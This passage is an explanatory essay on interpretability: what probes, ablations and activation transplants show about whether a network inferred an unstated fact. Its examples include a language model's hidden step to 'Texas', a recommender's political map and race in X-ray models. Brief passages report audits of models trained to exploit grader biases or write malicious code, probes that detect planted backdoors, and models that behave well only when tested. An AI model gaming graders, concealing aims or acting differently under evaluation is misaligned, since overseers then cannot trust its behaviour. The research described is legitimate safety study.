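# When a neural network counts as having inferred something it never outputs

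## What happens between a network's input and its output

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parts. It takes in numbers that stand for a text, an image or a person's history on a website, transforms them in a series of steps called layers, and produces numbers that stand for its answer, such as the next word of a text or a ranking of accounts to follow. Anyone with full access to the network can look at every number in between. Researchers sometimes find a fact in these intermediate numbers that is not stated in the input or the output. It is not obvious whether the network inferred the fact or only contains traces from which an outsider with the right tools could reconstruct it.

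In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completes it with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the researchers found an internal state that corresponds to Texas. When they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

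The other case is the recommender system that the social network X uses to suggest accounts to follow. Nobody gave it the political opinions of its users. In *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (2026), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reconstructed the system's internal map of users from suggestions that volunteers in France had received. They found a line through the map along which users fall roughly in order from political left to right. In *Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (2026), they point out that the system holds no explicit record that "this user is conservative".

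### Weights and activations

A network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs do well by some chosen measure. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next. The network uses them to compute new activations for each input, layer by layer, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. In a simple layer, the network multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a grid of weights, adds constants that were also set in training, and applies a simple function to each result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The results then go to the next layer. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which proposes where to draw the line between a model and the system around it, counts the weights as part of the model and the user's prompt as outside it.

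The weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku presumably store, in some form, the fact that Dallas is in Texas, whatever input the model is processing and even when it isn't running. The activations represent Texas when the model processes the Dallas sentence, but they need not when it translates a recipe. So a claim that the model knows where Dallas is concerns what its weights would produce over many inputs, whereas a claim that it arrived at Texas while answering this question concerns one forward pass. Some definitions of knowledge cover both, such as the one in *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026), which locates a system's knowledge in both its learned parameters and the intermediate values it computes for a given input. That may be a sensible definition of knowledge, but it is too broad to settle whether a network drew a conclusion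 on a particular occasion.

The recommender fits the division less well. X computes a position for each user in advance, during training, and looks it up whenever it makes suggestions, so the political ordering is not recomputed in each forward pass. It is closer to a stored conclusion about one person than to general knowledge like the location of Dallas.

### Two meanings of "inference"

In machine learning, "inference" usually means running a trained model. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the process in which an AI applies what it learnt in training to generate outputs from an input. In this sense, a model performs inference whether it answers "Austin", "Houston" or gibberish. Elsewhere, the word means drawing a conclusion. California's privacy statute, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California AG Interprets Inferences Under CCPA*, defines inferences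 as the derivation of information or conclusions from facts, evidence or another source. The paper on Volterra kernels uses both senses, describing a trained model as a fixed system "for inference" and defining inference as drawing conclusions from knowledge.

The EU's AI Act treats a "capability to infer" as a mark of an AI system. Recital 12 explains this as the process of obtaining outputs, together with the ability to derive models or algorithms from data. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) counts a system as having this capability whenever data, and not only the developers' own rules, have shaped how it turns inputs into outputs. X's recommender easily meets that condition, as does any spam filter that learned from examples, but meeting it doesn't settle whether the recommender inferred a given user's politics.

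From here on, "inference" means drawing a conclusion that the input does not state, and running a model is always a "forward pass".

### How a transformer builds up an answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as tokens, each a word or part of one. For each token, the model maintains a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. This description goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and most work on the inside of language models now relies on it.

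Each layer changes the stream in two stages. An attention module brings in information from other token positions, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write the two stages as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

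$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The plus signs mean that each component adds its output to the stream instead of overwriting it. The stream at any layer is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far, which lets researchers ask what each component contributed.

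At the start, the stream contains little beyond the identity of the current token. At the end, the model multiplies it by a final grid of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next word. Any inference the model makes must happen between these two points. Researchers can follow this process on the Dallas sentence with the Jacobian lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It turns an activation into a ranked list of the words that the activation would make the model more likely to produce, on average over many contexts. *MicroLens* (2026) applies it to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small model from Google. At the token "Dallas", "Texas" is among the top five words from layer 6 onwards, though "Dallas" itself still ranks first initially. At the last token, where the model has to produce the answer, "Texas"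 appears at layer 23 and "Austin" only at layer 26.

We would expect that order if the model first found the state and then its capital, but the order alone cannot show that the later step depends on the earlier one. Dallas does not seem to be an isolated case. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports on 100 questions of the same form, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. An automated method recovered internal features for the middle step in 97 of them, and suppressing those features made the correct answer less probable.

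### Directions that stand for concepts

A network's activations can be written as a list of thousands of numbers and treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. "An internal state for Texas" may correspond to a direction in that space, and how far the point lies along that direction may indicate how strongly the concept is present. Looking for a single number that represents Texas mostly fails, because individual neurons in these networks tend to respond to several unrelated things.

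Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction for some concept were (0.6, 0.8). How far the activation lies along that direction is given by their dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results: 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Real activations have far more numbers, but the calculation is the same.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations. As Barez and colleagues state it, the hypothesis also includes the causal claim that adding a concept's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, should shift the model's behaviour in the corresponding way. In the strong version, an activation is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its strength on the current input. A related idea, superposition, would explain why single neurons are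 so hard to interpret. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, those concepts must share neurons.

The evidence supports a modest version of this hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite simple classifiers that find concepts along single directions in many models, and experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding one direction. They also cite concepts that interact nonlinearly or spread over several subspaces, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Even when one direction works for a concept, the model may also represent that concept elsewhere, which matters when someone claims to have removed it.

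In a recommender, directions on the map affect the output directly. According to papers that X has published, its system scores a possible suggestion by taking the dot product of two positions on the map, after adjusting one of them for the kind of link in question. A dot product adds up agreement along every perpendicular direction, so two users who lie far out on the same side of the left-right line get a higher score for it, other things being equal. This happens whether or not anyone has named the line. The name comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who searched for the direction that best matched separate estimates of users' politics. The effect doesn't seem to need a system as elaborate as X's. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) found that recommenders form such maps from minimal data of a kind that every platform has.

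### What "did it infer this?" asks

Asking whether a network has inferred something it never outputs involves at least five questions. Three are about representation, and Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, take them from mainstream theories of the subject. On these theories, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about it, influences behaviour in a way that matters for the task, and can misrepresent it. Inference raises a fourth question, which is where the content came from. People who audit models also want to know whether the model could have reported it.

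1. Is the information there? Researchers usually test this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the fact from the activations. A successful probe shows less than one might think. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond: good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, and the pond would still not represent it.

2. Does anything depend on it? A network can carry information that no later step uses. To find out, researchers remove the information and see whether the output changes. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the left-right line out of their reconstruction, the accounts it suggested became politically more diverse.

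3. Does the model treat it as that content? Damage to almost any part of a network may spoil an answer, so a worse answer after removal does not show that the missing part stood for Texas. "Sacramento" is more telling, because it is the answer that California calls for. The condition about error belongs here too. If a model places a city in the wrong state and goes on to name the wrong state's capital, the internal state has content that can be false.

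4. Could the model report it? Some of what a language model computes is in a form that it could put into words if asked, and much is not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes models that still parse text and write fluently after researchers suppress the verbalizable part, while their more complex internal reasoning suffers. The recommender has no words to report anything with, so reportability cannot be a requirement for every kind of system unless one is prepared to say that recommenders never infer.

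5. Was it worked out or merely carried along? Had the prompt mentioned Texas, finding Texas in the activations would be no surprise. A model might also have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin" and skip the state altogether; Lindsey and colleagues found that a shortcut of this kind operates alongside the two-step route. For the recommender the question is harder. A list of the politicians somebody follows comes close to stating that person's politics, and one could argue that the system only compresses what the list already says.

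These answers can differ. For example, a probe may find a fact that the model never uses, or the model may use a fact that it could not report. In ordinary speech, "infer" covers all five at once because they usually occur together in people.

### Who needs an answer

Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of a network because its outputs alone don't show how it produced them. Two models can give identical answers on every test even though one uses a robust method and the other a brittle shortcut, and the difference appears only when conditions change. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might answer "Austin" with or without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

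This matters more to people who audit models for concealed knowledge or aims. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during the test, so auditors have begun to look inside models. In one model that researchers had trained to cater to the biases of the automated graders used in training, the Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In another, disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". An auditor who sees such a word has to decide whether it is part of what the model is doing or only an association prompted by the text, which depends far more on the second and third questions than on the first.

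Regulators and courts cannot wait for the science to settle before they address this problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing personal data "revealing" political opinions, with some exceptions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that if an unlabelled line inside a recommender falls under that prohibition, a vast family of AI systems breaks the law. If it does not, a platform could find the line with interpretability tools and use it to target people, while claiming that it had never profiled anyone. California's Attorney General has already issued an opinion on whether consumers may see the inferences a business generates about them internally. Its examples include "married" and "likely voter".

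Outsiders also have to work out what happens between input and output with much less access than a laboratory has. X has published large parts of its recommendation code, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced that code from what users see back to the components that produce it. At 13 points, the running code depended on models, services, lists or settings missing from the release. The components that determine how posts rank were among the hardest to inspect.

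## Information that can be read out of the activations

A fact is decodable if a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations. Whether a fact counts as decodable depends heavily on which kind of probe is allowed, and much of the disagreement about this criterion is about that choice.

### How a linear probe works

The most common choice is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced as a way to study what individual layers contribute. Its formula is

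$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer and token, $W$ is a grid of weights, $b$ is a list of constants, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability for each possible answer. For a yes-or-no property, $W$ is a direction and $b$ sets a threshold. The activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example have a dot product of 2.6. If $b$ is −2, the score is 0.6, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of about 65% for "yes".

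To build a probe for Texas, researchers would run the model on many sentences about cities, save the activations, and label each one by whether the city is in Texas. An algorithm then adjusts $W$ and $b$ to best fit the labels, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers score the probe on examples that they held back from training. If Dallas appears in both the training and test examples, the probe can succeed by recognising Dallas, so to test for something common to Texan cities, the researchers have to hold back every sentence about certain cities.

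### Why a linear readout is a reasonable test

A neuron in the next layer applies almost the same formula to the activations as a linear probe does. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a single neuron can pick out a feature in one step if the previous layer represents it linearly, but not if the representation is nonlinear.

The best argument for treating decodability as more than an outsider's reconstruction is that the network itself has parts that could read the information, whereas a pond has nothing that could read a word from its ripples. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, and a successful linear probe gives weights that the next layer could use to obtain the fact immediately.

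These weights need not point in the direction along which the network stores the concept. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a two-dimensional example in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. The network represents "cat" along (0.5, 0.87) and "happy" along (1, 0), so a text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 has the activation (4, 1.73). The probe for "cat" is (0, 1.15) and the probe for "happy" is (1, −0.58). Their dot products with the activation are 2 and 3, up to rounding. Each probe is at right angles to the other concept's direction, so the other concept adds nothing to its result.

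A probe's high accuracy does not show that the network could easily use the information the probe found. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes two conditions, both called "linear representation". Under the weaker one, a flat boundary divides the positive examples from the negative ones. Under the stricter one, a linear function computes the feature's value with only a small error on every input. Later layers can combine features that meet the stricter condition, but they cannot always combine features that meet only the weaker one. Accuracy measures how well a probe separates the examples, so even a highly accurate probe may have found a feature that meets only the weaker condition.

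### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, doubt that decodability reveals anything about a network at all. They start from the standard measure of how much one thing tells us about another, mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is our uncertainty about a property $T$ before we look at the activations $R$, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No calculation on data can increase the information that the data carry about something else (the data-processing inequality). A network computes its activations from the input sentence, so they cannot hold more information about $T$ than the sentence does.

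Activations also hold no less information than the sentence that produced them. They are long lists of finely graded numbers, and two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same list, so in principle someone could work backwards from the activations to the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues proved this for BERT, a language model from Google, but the argument applies to any network that keeps its inputs distinct.

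A powerful enough decoder can therefore recover from the activations whatever it could have recovered from the text. For example, a decoder that recovers the word "Dallas" and looks it up in an atlas will output "Texas", even if the network has never learned any geography. The same applies to X's recommender, because X computes its map from data that contain at least as much information about users' politics as the map does. If any decoder is allowed, everything the input implies can be decoded at every layer, so we cannot use decodability to determine what the network inferred.

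Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that researchers estimating mutual information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They used this approach in eleven languages to compare BERT's activations with word vectors that ignore context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 bits given the word vector and to 0.23 bits given BERT's activation. BERT's activations were more informative than the word vectors in only five of the eleven languages. Even for grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, their advantage was never more than 12%. Much of the information that probes detect in such tasks may simply be the word's identity.

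### Information that a limited reader can use

Some of those estimates favoured the plain word vectors, a result the theorem rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and they agree that how easily a probe can extract a property is worth measuring. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a way to measure this. In their example, intercepted messages in code reveal the enemy's plans in terms of mutual information, since unlimited computing power would break the code, but the messages are useless to anyone without that power.

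Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that a reader is able to use:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average error any method in the set $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when given $X$, where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to the right answer. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can achieve without $X$. Subtracting the first from the second gives ordinary mutual information if the set contains every possible method, and something close to what a linear probe measures if it contains only linear ones.

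Computation can create usable information under this definition. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1, and that we want to know whether they differ. No linear probe on $x$ and $y$ can get this right in all four cases. Whatever its weights, its scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as its scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the first two scores cannot both be above a threshold while the other two are both below it. Now add a layer with two neurons, one computing $x - y$ and the other $y - x$, with negative results set to zero. If $x$ and $y$ differ, one neuron outputs 1 and the other 0. If they are the same, both output 0. A linear probe can now get the answer by adding the two outputs, even though they contain no information that was not already in $x$ and $y$.

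When a linear probe for a property fails on the input but succeeds several layers later, the layers in between have done computation that a decoder would otherwise have to do. Probe accuracy commonly rises with depth in this way, at least for the categories that a network learns to output. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* reports that linear separability increased steadily with depth, and attributes this to the last layer, which can only separate categories linearly.

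The definition does not specify which reader's abilities should determine $\mathcal{V}$. Linear methods are about right for a single neuron in the next layer, but all the remaining layers together can do much more, so a linear probe may underestimate the information available to them. An analyst can do still more, and can also use outside knowledge. It seems best to choose the reader that the claim is about. If the claim is that the network inferred something, that reader is the rest of the network, and the analyst's outside knowledge should not count.

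One alternative is to allow complex probes but penalize their complexity, as *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) does. A property then counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

Limiting a probe does not show how much of its accuracy comes from what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to estimate this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, so that "walk", say, might always count as an adverb, and trained probes of the same design to predict those labels. ELMo cannot have learned the random labels, so to predict them a probe has to recognise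 each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy between the two tasks selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy on part of speech (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe is barely more accurate than the linear one on the real task, and it memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first.

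Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, although much of knowing a language is having memorised its words. Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model through prompts instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Activations that make words easy to identify will help any probe to memorise, so selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe.

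Another check is to train the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. An untrained network still mostly preserves its input, so a probe may do well on it. Only the probe's advantage on the trained network can be credited to training. According to earlier work that Hewitt and Liang cite, the two kinds of network are easier to tell apart when the probe is trained on few examples. Even a large advantage would not show what the model did on a particular occasion, because training might have built Texas into the starting vector for "Dallas".

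### A readable unit that does nothing

All of these checks concern what a reader could get from the activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network by hand in which the next layer could read a fact and doesn't. The network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units:

$$u_1 = i + j \qquad u_2 = i + j + k \qquad u_3 = k$$

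$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot u_1 + 1 \cdot u_2 + 0 \cdot u_3$$

For the input (2, 3, 4), the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe that copies the first unit predicts $i + j$ perfectly for every input. But the output gives the first and third units a weight of zero, so changing the 5 to 500 would leave the output at 9. The presence of the 5 and the 4 in the hidden units therefore doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third.

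The 5 is very easy to read. The probe has nothing to memorise, and the unit could affect the output if a single weight were different. No better probe would therefore have revealed that the unit is idle. Finding that out takes an intervention, such as changing or removing the unit.

Training does not obviously prevent a network like this, since a unit that never affects the output does not worsen the score that training improves. Activations can also hold information left over from earlier processing, as Barez and colleagues point out. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a real model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It compared the features that a truth probe weighted most heavily with those the model's answer was most sensitive to. The overlap was far above chance, but only about 12%.

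### When a probe picks up something else

A probe will use whatever best predicts its training labels, which may not be the property the labels are named after. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to tell whether the model Qwen3-14B was reasoning deductively, inductively or abductively (finding the best explanation). The probes were right every time at layer 32 of 40. However, each kind of reasoning had its own set of questions, and one set offered two possible answers while the others offered four. When Sahoo and colleagues subtracted whatever they could predict from the question's source, the number of options and the response's length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance.

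The conclusion that the probes had detected only format goes further than this test allows. The source of a question and its kind of reasoning coincided exactly, so subtracting one also subtracted the other, and accuracy would have collapsed even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning. The result does show that the original 100% accuracy was no evidence that the model represents kinds of reasoning. To separate the two, researchers would need data in which source and kind vary independently.

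Earlier studies trained probes to distinguish test questions from ordinary use and took their success as a sign that models recognise tests. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions and real users' messages. Devbunova then rewrote users' messages in the format of a benchmark, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of the conversationally worded test items as tests. A new probe, trained on data that mixed both formats with both contexts, classified only 7.2% of the benchmark-style user messages as tests and recognised all of the conversational test items.

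Devbunova does not claim that models are unaware of being tested. The better probe may be evidence that the activations contain information beyond format, but it was tested on new examples from the same four collections used to train it. The conversational test items all came from one dataset of dialogues, which the probe might have learned to recognise. To rule this out, researchers could test it on conversational items from elsewhere.

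If researchers know of a likely confound, they can also build it into the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will help when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes still scored higher than the control, with an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The result shows that the probes detect something besides position, but it doesn't identify what they detect.

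For some purposes a reliable correlate is enough. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes, built without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, that detected when a model with a deliberately planted backdoor was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a probe is useful whether or not the model itself relies on the direction the probe reads, as long as the correlation holds in new conditions. A claim that the model inferred something requires more evidence. A successful probe with good controls shows that information predicting the fact is present at a certain place in the network in a form that later layers could use, and it gives researchers a place to intervene.

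### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A linear probe may fail simply because it was trained on too few examples or on the wrong layer. The probes that Sahoo and colleagues trained on Qwen3-14B were near chance in the early layers and perfect at layer 32. Anyone who had tried only an early layer would have concluded that the model did not encode the information.

The property may also be present in a form that no linear probe can read. In the example of $x$ and $y$, a linear probe on the two numbers cannot tell whether they differ, but a network could carry them unchanged almost to the end and then base its answer on whether they differ. Whether a linear probe succeeds can also depend on how the property is labelled. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, cite the state of the board during a game as something that models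 encode nonlinearly, whereas Garg and colleagues list game states among the things that linear probes have read. Both can be true if a model represents each piece as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine or theirs" would then succeed, but a probe for "black or white" would have to combine this with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do for the same reason that it cannot tell whether $x$ and $y$ differ.

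A linear probe can fail even when every feature does have its own direction, because the directions may be too crowded. Garg and colleagues consider a layer that represents $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. A nonlinear decoder can recover all of them exactly if the number of dimensions is in proportion to $k \log(m/k)$. For linear probes to read them all accurately, the number must be at least in proportion to

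$$\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log\frac{m}{k}$$

Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the space required if they can be read out with nonlinear methods, but comes closer to quadrupling it if they must be read out with linear probes. Linear probes require more space because each one picks up a little interference from every other active feature, and this adds up. If a network's size falls between the two bounds, it could represent every feature as a direction and some linear probes could still fail.

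Elhage and colleagues suspect that nonlinear representations are generally inefficient for networks. If so, when a linear probe trained on plenty of data fails at every layer, that is some evidence that the information is absent. The evidence is not strong because, as Bartoszcze and colleagues say, there is much better support for the claim that some features are linear than that all are. If a platform searched its recommender for a political direction and found none, it could not conclude from this alone that its suggestions did not depend on users' politics.

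## Information whose removal changes the output

A network causally uses information when its later computation depends on that information, so information held only in the idle units of the hand-built network doesn't count. The usual test is ablation, removing a component or a direction from the activations and seeing what changes.

### Removing a direction

To ablate a concept, researchers train a linear probe for it and take the probe's direction, $w$. They then subtract from the activation $h$ whatever lies along that direction:

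$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Here $\|w\|$ is the length of $w$. In the earlier example, the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1, had a dot product of 2.6. The formula therefore subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The new activation's dot product with the direction is zero. The same is true of every activation altered this way, so the probe gives the same result for every input. The researchers let the model finish its forward pass from the altered activation and compare the output with the original.

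Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the concept along another. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore kept training probes and removing their directions until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They did this to BERT's final activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. BERT could see the word in this test, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

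| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
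| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing that information did not hurt performance on the task. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with importance to the task. Six is too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a probe can easily detect a property that the prediction doesn't depend on.

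That finding holds only for the end of the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the target word, as in BERT's training, and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead, BERT's accuracy at predicting the word fell somewhat. BERT may use the boundaries in its middle layers and then retain them without using them, so anyone who claims that a model uses some information should specify in which layers.

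The control, which removes random directions instead, matters most for grammatical relations. Removing grammatical relations means removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, which would leave very little whichever directions were removed. With the target word hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after removing either grammatical relations or random directions. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, that version of the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

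### A network that counts

The layers where information can be decoded may also differ from the layers where it affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count from one to ten squares and rectangles in an image. Such a model splits the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An additional classification token collects information from the patches, and the model produces its answer from that token.

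Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from a single token. To test for causal influence, they transplanted activations from one image to another instead of deleting them. In the simplest pair, one image contained a square and a rectangle, and the other contained only the square.

Huang and Chang tested a vision model that counts objects by moving activations from an image with two objects into an image with one. Both images contained the same square. In the middle layers, moving the square's activation changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from patches that contained objects. In the final layers, probes on the same kind of patch were over 90% accurate, but moving the activation did not change the answer. Probes on the classification token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but moving its activation changed the answer only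 in the final layers. The pattern held in 20 pairs of images.

The clearest result is that the patches are inert in the final layers, since attention seems to have stopped carrying information from them to the classification token by then. It is less clear that the count in the classification token is unused in the middle layers, because later layers may still be adding information from the patches that could override a transplanted count.

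Some patches affected the answer even though probes could not read the count from them. These patches may not have held the count. In a case with three objects, transplanting the rectangle's activation raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The patches may have carried vaguer information, such as the presence of other objects, which a probe might have detected. The probes were also trained on only 750 images, which is not many for activations of 768 numbers.

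### Which part of a direction has the effect

A probe's direction may mix features that later layers use with features that they ignore. Tiwari and colleagues separated these two kinds of features for their truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer wrongly. Removing the whole direction at layer 20 switched the answer between "True" and "False" for 18.1% of statements.

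They then split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. This one had 16,384 features. They ranked the features in several ways and removed 16 at a time.

| What was removed | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score on real inputs | 17.6 |
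| 16 features ranked highly both for the probe and for the model's answer | 12.1 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe's direction | 6.8 |
| 16 random features | 0.7 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so these removals did not simply break it. The size of the change doesn't explain the result either. The 16 best-aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation's length, while the 16 that ranked highly on both lists made up 5.7%. Alignment is a poor measure of a feature's contribution because it ignores how active the feature is, and a perfectly aligned feature that is never active contributes nothing.

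It is less clear what the effective features represent. In one test, 86 of the 90 switched answers went from "True" to "False", which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that the features carry evidence of truth. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so most switches would have gone that way anyway. "True" answers still switched at a higher rate (12%, against 4% of "False" answers), but features that represented a tendency to say "True" regardless of the facts would also produce this difference.

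### Patient race in chest X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists apparently cannot do. Race was also readable from the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that such networks are at risk of using race in their diagnoses.

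Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that information must be readable from a model's features for the model to use it in its predictions, but that being readable is not sufficient. Suppose a detector's last hidden layer holds two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the detector scores disease by $x_1 + x_2$. If race corresponds to $x_1 - x_2$, a probe can read race perfectly from the same numbers the detector uses, even though race makes no difference to the disease score.

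Glocker and colleagues also examined whether unequal error rates were a sign that detectors used race. In one dataset, a detector set to wrongly clear 20% of patients with an abnormality wrongly cleared 25% of Black patients with one. After the researchers resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease rates, it wrongly cleared 21% of Black patients with an abnormality, so most of that gap seems to come from the makeup of the test set. Gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs remained, and none of these tests removed information about race from the network.

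In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 230,697 X-rays to test the removal of 24 patient characteristics from six general-purpose image models, whose features can serve as the basis for a diagnostic classifier. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the features that it could linearly predict, trained new classifiers for ten medical findings, and measured how much the AUROC fell.

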